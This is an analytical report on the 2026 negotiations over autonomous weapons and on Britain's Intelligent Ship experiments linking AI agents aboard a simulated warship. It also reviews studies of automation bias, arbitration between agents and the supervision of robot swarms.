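In 2023 the experts agreed that control over such weapons is needed to uphold international law, and listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to comply. The 2025 version of the chair's later draft, known as the rolling text, went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines Britain's term "context-appropriate", the American term "judgement" and the "control" that campaigners demand. The draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination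 of one or more weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention. An uncrewed vessel, a planner and a launcher that fire without further human input could together fit that description, but a decision aid whose user orders the attack would not.

The United States and Russia helped to weaken the report that the experts adopted in September 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes a newsletter that favours a treaty, but also gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed at the Review Conference in November. A majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

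By Thursday evening the proposal was full of alternatives in square brackets, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". Friday's draft included a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain. Supporters of a treaty then made repeated concessions, until the text provided only for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the second phrase is almost identical to words in the convention's full title. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

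Jurist reports that the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" that went as far as the consensus rule allowed.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty mandate. They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as states that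 either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, such as the political declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. It has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

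The naval examples partly support both sides. As Russia's argument would suggest, existing law applies to the ship that plans an attack as well as the one that fires. But it does not settle how far a captain may rely on a track that no one aboard can confirm, or whether linking two approved systems requires a new legal review. A binding text could answer such questions only if its drafters considered networks.

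Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a new treaty made the same way might not bind their navies.

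## The British Intelligent Ship experiments

Military policies call for human judgement, involvement or control, but they don't specify how officers should work with several AI systems that also work with one another. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studied this in a project called Intelligent Ship. Dstl's contractors built AI programs, called agents, for many of the main jobs aboard a warship, linked them in a simulator, and had naval officers use them.

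The project began with the *Competition document* (2019), a £1 million call for proposals from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which pays outside suppliers to do research for the Ministry of Defence. DASA awarded another £3 million for a second phase to suppliers including CGI, Rolls-Royce and Nottingham Trent University, according to Shephard's *DASA doles out funding for Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021). Tate and colleagues write that in this phase Dstl wanted AI applications to make "collective decisions, both with and without human operator judgement".

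*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) defines "Agents for Decision Making" as any group of agents, or of agents and operators, that has to make "a collective decision" in some area of the ship's work. Membership depends on the decision, so the navigation agent belongs to one group during route planning and to another during an attack. The screen an officer uses to take part also counts as part of the group, because its design affects what the officer decides. The definition covers groups made up entirely of software, and it doesn't require anyone to be accountable for the result.

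All the agents served one simulated ship under one captain. The findings are therefore most relevant to how people and software share decisions within a ship. They provide little evidence about what happens when two captains disagree or a radio link fails.

### From a written order to a weapon

The agents exchanged data and tasks through the Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network, or ISAIN, which CGI built from open-source software. Each agent came with a converter that translated its data into a common format, but Cooke and Tate report that problems remained because suppliers handled times, headings and positions differently. Such a mismatch may be harmless while an agent works alone but ruin a plan that combines its output with another agent's.

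The second phase used ten agents from the project's suppliers and one, SYCOIEA, from another Dstl programme. In the test scenario, the ship scouts ahead of a carrier group. An agent called KNOT turns the written mission order into a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts that other agents can query. Naval orders follow a NATO format, but ordinary language software handles their free text poorly, so the supplier trained a special model. If KNOT misread a restriction on where the ship may go, every agent that queried the graph would rely on the same error. After KNOT has processed the order, GALILEO breaks the mission into tasks and allocates them to agents.

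The Alternative Futures Planning Officer, or AFPO, tests courses of action that people or software have proposed. It uses a neural network to predict where other vessels and aircraft will be. During the mission, it raises an alert and generates a new plan if events are moving away from the intended outcome.

TACNAV steers the ship by the international collision regulations. It can also choose a course that makes the ship harder to detect or gives a weapon a clear field of fire. The Artificial Chief Engineer, or ACE, manages power and propulsion, and can favour quiet running, fuel economy or availability. If the ship suffers damage, IBIS ranks the repairs and estimates how long they will take.

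Red Mirror predicts what the enemy will do next. When it searches for a submarine, it assumes that the submarine has detected the ship and is passing through, shadowing, attacking or withdrawing. It uses this assumption and the submarine's observed and maximum speeds to mark the area where the submarine is probably operating. If the submarine hasn't detected the ship, the prediction starts from a false assumption.

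Tate and colleagues list the agents and officers that took part in each main decision:

| Decision | Agents | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | KNOT, GALILEO, AFPO, ACE, TACNAV | Commanding officer |
| Updating the route | TACNAV, AFPO, ACE, SYCOIEA, and a display called IRIS | Officer of the watch |
| Responding to threats | SYCOIEA, TACNAV, Red Mirror | Air warfare officer, principal warfare officer |
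| Responding to damage | SYCOIEA, TACNAV, ACE, IBIS | Principal warfare officer, marine engineering officer |

TACNAV takes part in all four decisions, while no officer takes part in more than two. The software therefore provides much of the continuity between the decisions, and a fault in it could affect all four.

The agents also had no common source for the mission's priorities. Some inferred them from the command aim and others from the state of damage control, which worried the suppliers. Two agents could each work correctly and still conflict, for instance if ACE prioritised saving fuel while TACNAV prioritised speed.

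### SYCOIEA

SYCOIEA (System Coordinating Operational Interaction for Effects Assignment) evaluates threats and recommends weapons. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* reports that it can do this for one ship or a whole force, and that the Royal Navy demonstrated it aboard ship in 2021. Its developers designed it for air defence and later added surface vessels and submarines.

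According to DASA's *Competition document* (2020), SYCOIEA handles uncertainty with fuzzy logic and other AI techniques. Fuzzy logic lets a contact belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Under a strict rule, a contact might count as fast at 250 m/s but not at 249. In a fuzzy system, a contact at 240 m/s might be "fast" to degree 0.8 and "closing" to degree 0.9. A common way to combine the two is to take the lower value, so the contact would be "fast and closing" to degree 0.8. Using degrees removes the sudden jump at 250 m/s, but an officer could easily misread 0.8 as an 80% probability that the contact is hostile.

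The operator can accept or veto SYCOIEA's recommendations, depending on the automation mode, so SYCOIEA appears to offer both approval mode and veto mode. The public descriptions don't include the calculation it uses to assign weapons, which may differ from the formula for expected survivors described earlier. DASA reported that operators in early experiments maintained their workload, situation awareness and performance when several new threats appeared, but it gave no figures. Those experiments took place before Dstl connected SYCOIEA to the other agents.

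### The final evaluation of the second phase

Dstl held four evaluations at its Command Lab, a simulated operations room near Portsmouth. In the scenario, an enemy blockades a waterway and harasses merchant ships. A British carrier group has to keep the waterway open, and the simulated ship goes ahead to gather information. The team set the scenario in the English Channel because good data and models of it were available.

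Dstl's military advisers, experienced Royal Navy officers, played the commanding officer, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. Each used one to three agents. The early evaluations ran whole phases of the mission, which proved inefficient. For the last two evaluations, the team switched to vignettes of about 30 minutes, which it could restart after a fault or repeat.

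The final evaluation compared two ways of using the same agents. In one, the agents were separate decision aids, and the officers passed information between the agents. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly and gave the officers their joint output. The five runs covered entry planning, the transit and encounters with probing enemy forces, air defence, and damage control.

After each vignette, the officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust in automation. Cooke and Tate report that linking the agents seemed to make the work feel less rushed, and may also have made it less mentally demanding. Tate and colleagues add that both effects appeared mainly in air defence and damage control.

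Officers appeared to have less situation awareness during entry planning, the transit and the probes when the agents were linked, possibly because officers understand a plan less well when they no longer develop it themselves. When the agents are separate, an officer has to read a prediction from Red Mirror before passing it to another agent. Linking the agents saves this work but also removes a chance to notice that the prediction is wrong.

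Linking the agents thus appeared to help in air defence and to do harm in planning. However, five runs are too few to rule out a loss of awareness in air defence, so they do not establish that a crew should link the agents when missiles are coming and keep them separate while planning. If people control automatic fire mostly through choices they make beforehand, as several accounts of meaningful human control allow, a poor understanding of the plan may also be more harmful than it looks, because the officer would carry it into the raid.

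Propensity to trust also fell when the agents were linked. The questionnaire measured propensity with statements about automation in general, such as "Automated systems generally work well", and trust in the system itself with separate statements, such as "I can rely on the system". Cooke and Tate report a fall in propensity, while Tate and colleagues describe the same result as lower trust in the system. A change in propensity is harder to interpret than a change in trust in the system, because half an hour with one simulator should not greatly alter an experienced officer's general view of automation. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, because an officer who trusts immature software less may be judging it correctly.

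The team also reversed Red Mirror's role to test how predictable the simulated ship was. This version, called Blue Mirror, used only what an enemy could observe. It predicted the ship's changes of course with 50% to 90% accuracy, depending on the width of the sector it had to name, which ranged from 10 to 40 degrees. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time for the narrowest sectors and 11% for the widest. The ship was predictable partly because TACNAV follows the collision regulations, which exist to make ships predictable. This would help a captain who has to answer for the ship's movements, but it would also help an enemy aim at the ship.

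### Why the results are only indicative

If one adviser filled each role and completed one set of questionnaires per run, the five runs produced 25 sets of answers. The same few people gave all of them, so they are not independent observations. The advisers never swapped roles, so the analysts couldn't separate the effect of a role from the habits of the person in it. Cooke and Tate also point out that younger officers with more digital experience might have responded differently.

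The questionnaires covered about 15 measures: six of workload, three of situation awareness and six of trust. Suppose that linking changed none of them and that the measures were independent. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false finding would be

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

The real measures are related to one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why one or two "potentially significant" effects are weak evidence. Neither publication gives the size of any effect.

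The order of the runs is another difficulty, and Cooke and Tate describe it inconsistently. In describing the method, they say the separate agents came first, but in discussing the results, they say the linked agents did, as do Tate and colleagues in their paper. The linked runs probably came first, since both publications give that order as a possible explanation for the lower awareness in those runs, when the officers would still have been learning the screens. Practice cannot explain why the linked runs felt less rushed, because it should have made the later, separate runs easier. The workload finding is therefore somewhat stronger than the awareness finding, unless the officers were tired by the end.

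Training was also short, because the team had only two weeks to connect the agents, remove faults, train the officers and run the evaluation. The agents' screens differed in style and maturity, and suppliers had added some of them to software intended to run without people, so the officers' frustration with an agent might have come more from its screen than from its advice.

The officers also rated their own situation awareness, so an officer who had confidently misread the picture would score well. A stricter test would be to pause the simulation and ask the officers where each contact was and what it was about to do. The publications also do not report whether linking led to better decisions. Cooke and Tate recommend measuring results more directly in future.

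The experiments used clean data from a simulation, and ISAIN included functions to correct and fill in any faulty data. Tests of American systems showed that real radars produce duplicate tracks, misplaced targets and gaps, but the agents never had to handle these. If bad data had passed from one agent to the next, the results of linking them might have been considerably worse.

CGI and DIEM Analytics ran the evaluation and had also developed parts of the system, so they had an interest in good results. That interest makes the findings on awareness and trust more credible than they would otherwise be. Dstl chose not to compare the simulated ship with a present-day operations room because officers know the existing equipment so well that the comparison would have been unfair. The evaluation therefore can't show whether linked agents would improve on current practice.

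### Why the officers kept talking

In the first two evaluations, the officers often used voice calls to check that the system was doing what they needed. Many tasks ran in the background, and the screens gave little confirmation that an agent had started on one.

Suppose the principal warfare officer wants the ship to turn so that a gun can fire. A human helmsman would repeat the order aloud. In a linked system, SYCOIEA sends the request through the network to TACNAV, and the officer may see nothing until the ship turns. If it doesn't turn, TACNAV may still be calculating, may have found no safe course, or may never have received the request. Each case needs a different response, and an officer who can't tell them apart doesn't know whether there is still time to change the order.

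*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) reports that the officers' trust and situation awareness suffered when they could not tell whether an agent had no answer or was still looking for one. A voice call was a reasonable precaution, but a colleague looking at similar screens might not know either.

CGI built dashboards to show the messages passing through the system and installed them for the final evaluation, but the servers lacked the capacity to run them at the same time as the agents. The final results therefore come from a system without the main remedy for a known fault, which may partly explain the lower awareness with linked agents.

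Voice calls were generally less frequent when the agents were linked, though not in every vignette. The officers may have had all the information they needed, or they may have checked less, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of calls alone.

If the system confirmed every task, officers would not have time to read all the confirmations during a missile raid. Cooke and Tate propose messages that vary with the pace of events and the crew's trust in the system. The crew would then have to know which messages the system was omitting, or silence would again be ambiguous.

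### A conflict between navigation and weapons

Tate and Cooke use "arbitration" to mean resolving conflicting outputs or courses of action from two or more agents "in an explainable way". In the second phase, an agent called CIAO arbitrated between TACNAV and SYCOIEA. The project had few other conflicts to study, since most areas of work had only one agent.

Tate and Cooke mention the need to balance safe passage against a clear line of sight for a weapon. In an invented example, a frigate is heading north in the Channel while a passenger ferry crosses from the right and a suspected missile approaches from the west. TACNAV recommends turning 40 degrees to the right to pass behind the ferry. The frigate's gun, near the bow, cannot fire at anything more than 120 degrees off the bow. The missile is now 90 degrees off the bow, but the turn would put it at 130 degrees, so SYCOIEA recommends holding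 course.

Turning 25 degrees and slowing down would leave the missile at 115 degrees, where the gun can still reach it. But the frigate would pass closer to the ferry, and ACE would have to confirm that the engines could slow the ship in time. Suppose a collision with the ferry counts as ten times as bad as a missile hit on the frigate. The expected loss, measured in missile hits, is then the chance of a hit plus ten times the chance of a collision.

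| Option | Chance of collision | Chance of missile hit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 20% | 10% | 2.10 |
| Turn 40 degrees | 0.1% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Turn 25 degrees and slow down | 1% | 10% | 0.20 |

The compromise is best on these figures, although it is neither agent's first choice. An arbitrator that can only pick between the two recommendations could not choose it.

### Four methods of arbitration

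Tate and Cooke considered rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods. They assessed each method by how well people could follow its reasoning, how quickly a decision had to be made and how complex the decision was, but published no scores. The ferry example shows how the methods differ.

One rule might be "avoid collisions before anything else", which selects the 40-degree turn. Another might be "keep the chance of collision below 2%, then protect the ship", which selects the compromise. A computer can apply either rule almost instantly, and an officer can read the rule and object to it. But people have to write the rules beforehand, and they may not have thought of a ferry and a missile arriving together.

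An optimisation algorithm searches for the option with the lowest expected loss, as in the table. Its answer depends on the weight people give to a collision. The 40-degree turn becomes the better choice if a collision counts as more than about 22 missile hits. The software can show the officer the scores and the weight. With three options the calculation is immediate, but with many ships and weapons the algorithm may find only a good answer instead of the best one.

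Bayesian methods update a probability as evidence arrives. In the table, the contact is certainly a missile. If the probability is only 30%, the expected loss is 0.10 for the 40-degree turn and 0.13 for the compromise, so the frigate should make the 40-degree turn. If the ship then detects a radar pulse that is four times as likely from a missile as from anything else, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or about 63%. The expected losses become 0.20 for the turn and 0.16 for the compromise, so the compromise is better. An officer can see that the pulse changed the recommendation, and can ask whether another ship has already counted the same pulse.

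CIAO used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. After long training, such an agent can choose almost instantly and may handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but its reasons are hard to extract because they consist of numbers adjusted over many trials. If the training seldom included ferries, the agent might undervalue them without anyone noticing. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, describe the same trade-off in combat simulations, where scripted agents are predictable but inflexible, while learning agents adapt but are hard to interpret.

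| Method | Speed in use | What an officer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost immediate | The rule that applied |
| Optimisation | Fast with few options, slower with many | The scores and weights |
| Bayesian methods | Fast for small problems, slower for large ones | The evidence and how far it moved the probability |
| Reinforcement learning | Almost immediate after slow training | The recommendation, and little of the reasoning |

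Designers can combine these methods. For example, a rule could exclude any course with a high risk of collision, and optimisation could choose among the rest. For a decision about firing, combining them this way seems safer than using reinforcement learning alone, because people can inspect the rule before the ship sails, when they have time to debate it.

The third phase of the project considered arbitration at several levels. One arbitrator might choose between two navigation agents, and a higher one might then rank whole courses of action by constraints such as available power. This divides a complex problem into manageable parts, but the lower level can discard the best answer. If one navigation agent proposes the 40-degree turn and the other the 25-degree turn, a navigation arbitrator that considers only collisions sends up the 40-degree turn. The higher arbitrator compares it with SYCOIEA's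 recommendation to hold course and picks the turn. It never receives the 25-degree compromise, yet an officer asked to approve the result would find that every level had worked as designed.

Passing several options upwards with their scores would avoid this, but it would require more computing and give the officer more to read. Agents would also need to specify which of their requirements are firm. SYCOIEA needs the frigate to keep the missile within 120 degrees of the bow, but not to hold its course. An arbitrator with that information could have found the compromise itself.

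### The third phase and the proposed team manager

According to DASA's *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023), a potential supplier asked Dstl whether the lack of a strong conclusion meant that the first two phases had been "a mess". Dstl replied that much had been "designed by accident and opportunity". It also acknowledged that operators needed to know more about what the software was doing and why.

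DASA's *The Intelligent Ship* (2023) offered up to £1.7 million for a single team to design a system around its operators. The third phase focused on air defence, with the Royal Navy's planned Future Air Dominance System in mind. DASA asked for scenarios demanding enough to bring the agents into conflict, so that the team could test arbitration properly.

The third-phase team based its proposed crew roles on air-defence tasks rather than existing ranks. It also developed a decision framework with three categories: full automation, augmentation and decision support. These combine human and machine work in different proportions, and the right one depends on features of the decision such as the time available, risk and complexity. The team went through a demanding air-defence scenario to find "hot-spots", moments when complexity or the need for speed puts pressure on the people and the system.

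The framework is most useful for identifying these moments before a ship meets them. It helps less with resolving them, because its criteria can conflict. An officer with 44 seconds to fire at a missile might well be able to judge a recommendation. With five seconds, the lack of time favours automation, but the chance that the contact is an airliner favours leaving the decision to a person. Tate and Cooke give no rule for choosing between the two. A navy would have to set one, which would be a decision about the use of force even if it looked like a technical setting.

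The level of automation could also change during a mission. Officers might work manually in peacetime to keep up their skills and learn the software's limits, then hand over more tasks as the threat grew. Tate and Cooke compare this with driver assistance in cars, where people must always know what they are responsible for. They want a clear policy on how and when levels change. Without one, an officer might believe the system was waiting for consent when it had already moved to veto mode.

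Tate and Cooke imagine the proposed manager for the human-autonomy team as a "teammate". It would divide tasks between people and agents, coordinate their timing and resources, and help the team adapt. It would also support the operators' awareness and control, help them trust the agents to the right degree, and apply ethical and policy limits. In the proposed structure, it sits alongside a top-level arbitrator that manages the others.

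A manager of this kind might have prevented some of the problems in the second phase. It could have given every agent the same priorities and alerted the principal warfare officer that TACNAV was still calculating. But it would also have considerable influence over who makes each decision. If it detected that the air warfare officer was overloaded and passed the identification of three contacts to an agent, the officer would have less work but also less control, possibly when one of the contacts was an airliner.

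The officer should therefore at least know about the transfer and be able to refuse or reverse it. The captain could also decide before the mission which tasks the manager may never move. Letting one program both allocate tasks and monitor human control creates a further danger, since a single fault could affect both. Tate and Cooke present the manager as a design concept and report no tests of one.

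They also question whether crews will always be able to fall back on manual control. Ships generally keep a manual mode for use after a failure or damage, but future systems may be too complex, or crews too small, for manual operation. An officer's right to switch off the agents would then be of limited value, because nobody could do the agents' work.

### After the third phase

The third phase was due to run until the end of 2024, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*. Dstl does not appear to have published full results from its evaluations or announced a fourth phase. Some of the most useful findings may therefore be unpublished, including whether officers could follow the arbitration.

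Related British work has continued under other names. Dstl is developing technology for the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect platforms and systems across the armed forces and with allies. Its stated aims include decisions at "machine-speed" and "increased lethality". The Royal Navy plans a "Hybrid Navy" that includes uncrewed vessels and swarming drones. In RUSI's *Hybrid Navy* (August 2026), the retired commodore Steve Prest argues that the navy needs to build an ecosystem and not only a fleet. Neither programme is a direct successor to Intelligent Ship, but both would connect far more systems than its one simulated warship, where Dstl's officers had trouble telling what eleven agents were doing even with clean data and no real enemy.

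## Experiments on operators who rely on automated advice or supervise many machines

In Dstl's comparison of linked and separate agents, officers rated their own situation awareness, but they were not tested on whether they would notice bad advice. Other researchers have measured awareness and error detection more directly, but usually with simpler tasks and often with people who have never served at sea. The main exception is an American naval programme from the 1990s, which worked with experienced officers.

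### TADMUS and the tactical picture

After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme to study how stress affects decisions in the operations room and how to reduce those effects. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that even experienced teams periodically lost track of events in simulated missions close to shore. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one. Some stuck to their first judgement of a contact regardless of what they learned later.

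The programme's engineers built a decision aid that left the judgement to the officers. One panel plotted a contact's height and range over time, so officers did not have to remember whether it was climbing. Another showed the planned responses and when each was due. A panel called "Basis for Assessment" listed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat, along with the assumptions behind that view, such as the assumption that the aircraft was armed.

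Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, tried an early version of the aid in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the aid and two without. The scenarios packed many ambiguous contacts into a short time. At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

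With the aid, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. There was no difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. The teams were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more contacts or illuminate more of them with radar. Some of the experts thought this was sensible, because both actions can provoke an aircraft that means no harm.

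The teams also talked less. This drop is easier to interpret than the fall in voice calls in the British evaluations because Morrison and colleagues coded what people said. The officers exchanged less sensor data aloud, which the aid now displayed. They queried ambiguous orders slightly more often, but that increase was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a well-designed display helps naval officers follow a crowded picture, although the developers ran the test themselves and eight teams is a small sample. The paper reports no runs in which the aid received false data, so the test does not show whether officers would catch the aid's mistakes. The officers spent most of their time on the panels they could read at a glance, but they valued the list of evidence and assumptions when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

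### Aircraft identification with unreliable advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes. The participants were 9,000 members of the public, not military personnel, from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. They had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

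Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background with an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

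Changing an answer can be right, since the advice may be correct, so it is more telling whether the changes corrected mistakes or introduced them. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that experience helps people use advice selectively. However, few people were near the top of the scale (only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly), and some other trait that goes with AI experience may explain part of the pattern. The survey also dates from 2022, so its "experienced" group was very different from people who now use language models every day.

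In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's in an estimated 8.3% of rounds, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

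The result offers hope that training can reduce automation bias, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a selective institution, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. They were also future army officers, not naval officers with years of experience with a particular system.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described their adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the instructions said it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as better calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. But both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong in the experiment, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. A ship's officers would be in a similar position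 if they knew that the navy had certified their planning software but not how often it made mistakes.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That probably overstates their reluctance, because the figure seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

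### Supervising many vehicles

People who supervise a group of uncrewed craft have to decide where to direct their attention as well as which information to trust. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied this on land in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, with field exercises at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used an algorithm that combined five components of workload to estimate the overall workload of one team's swarm commander, who directed robots of several types. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

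One person can therefore direct about 100 robots in some sense, but completing a mission is a weak test of control. An overloaded commander might finish searching an area without noticing that one craft had begun to follow a merchant ship. Adams and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of the number of working robots, because in a field exercise it changes along with the mission and the surroundings.

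The ratio of robots to commanders can also greatly overstate how many robots one person can manage, because it leaves out other people's work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles. The swarm commander set the objectives and revised the plan but did not command the swarm directly. An operator turned the plan into tactics. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff.

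Workload depends on how often the vehicles need a person's attention, and for how long. A rough measure is

share of time occupied = number of vehicles × time per request ÷ time between requests from each vehicle.

If six uncrewed vessels each send an officer a question every five minutes, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, the officer is busy 60% of the time. With nine vessels, the figure is 90%. But if 100 vessels work in five groups, and each group sends one question every five minutes, the officer is busy 50% of the time, less than with the six vessels.

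Delays grow much faster than the number of requests. If questions arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

time per request × share occupied ÷ (1 − share occupied).

A question waits 45 seconds on average with six vessels and 270 seconds with nine. Waits are longer during an attack because the questions arrive together. If all six vessels send questions at once, the last one waits two and a half minutes, long enough for even the slower missile in the earlier example to reach the frigate. A navy that sizes its crews by average workload may therefore have too few people during an attack, when control matters most.

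Allied IMPACT, a control station that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried together in 2018, was based partly on the idea of grouping vehicles. It grew out of an American design in which an operator calls a "play", such as inspecting a vessel, and software proposes which vehicles to send and by what route. The trial was part of Autonomous Warrior, an exercise that ran from 5 to 23 November at Jervis Bay in Australia, according to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019). Dstl said in its announcement of the exercise that such a station was needed because existing uncrewed systems tended to require at least one person each, at a purpose-built console, so larger fleets would need more operators.

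Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* describes one scenario from the wider exercise. A suspect fishing vessel enters the bay, and uncrewed systems in the air, on the surface and underwater gather information about it. The vessel's crew throw weapons overboard during a chase, and underwater vehicles then find them and read their serial numbers. The number of vehicles would be a poor measure of the operator's workload here, because an underwater search may need little attention for an hour, while a single surface craft chasing a boat through other traffic may need it constantly.

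The organisers had a tool for reviewing such missions that, among other functions, calculated measures of mission performance and showed the status and mode of each autonomous vehicle (Pongracic, 2019, *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*). These records can help a team work out what its vehicles did, but they do not measure what the operator understood at the time. Measuring that would require something like the questions that the TADMUS researchers asked officers during their scenarios. The operator's understanding is especially important to measure when software picks the vehicles, because an operator can call a sensible play without knowing which craft will carry it out.

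### Advice from several AI systems

An officer in a networked group may also receive assessments of one contact from several AI systems. No published experiment appears to have tested serving officers in this situation with language models as advisers. In two experiments from 2026, civilians received several AI assessments of the same case, and both experiments are relevant to the risk that officers will mistake agreement among the systems for confirmation.

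Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In the main study, 260 of them judged 50 cases each, with one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on their group, they predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered each case, read the advice and could then change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model.

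People were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, they were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task. When all three advisers were wrong and a person's first answer was right, the person kept that answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When two of the three advisers were wrong, people kept a correct first answer 60% to 75% of the time.

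A single dissenter also helped in panels of five. In the reoffending task, people switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time when one adviser disagreed. But when the panel split three to two, advice did not improve accuracy in any task. Disagreement can therefore prompt people to think again without helping them work out who is right.

Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable in this experiment, because unanimous panels were usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice based on both photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only this combined advice,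 while others also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed.

| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: people follow correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: people reject wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
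| Assessments conflict: people follow correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments conflict: people reject wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they saw the two assessments agree, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing them conflict made almost no difference. The participants treated agreement as evidence, although it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors.

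A navy might similarly want a ship's display to show what the radar and the emissions receiver each indicate about a contact's identity. These results suggest that officers could find the combined identity more convincing when the two match, even if both depend on the same faulty assumption. But judging a used car is very different from judging a radar contact, and the finding about wrong advice is based on only eight cars in each group. The planned test of whether separate assessments improved accuracy overall also fell just short of statistical significance.

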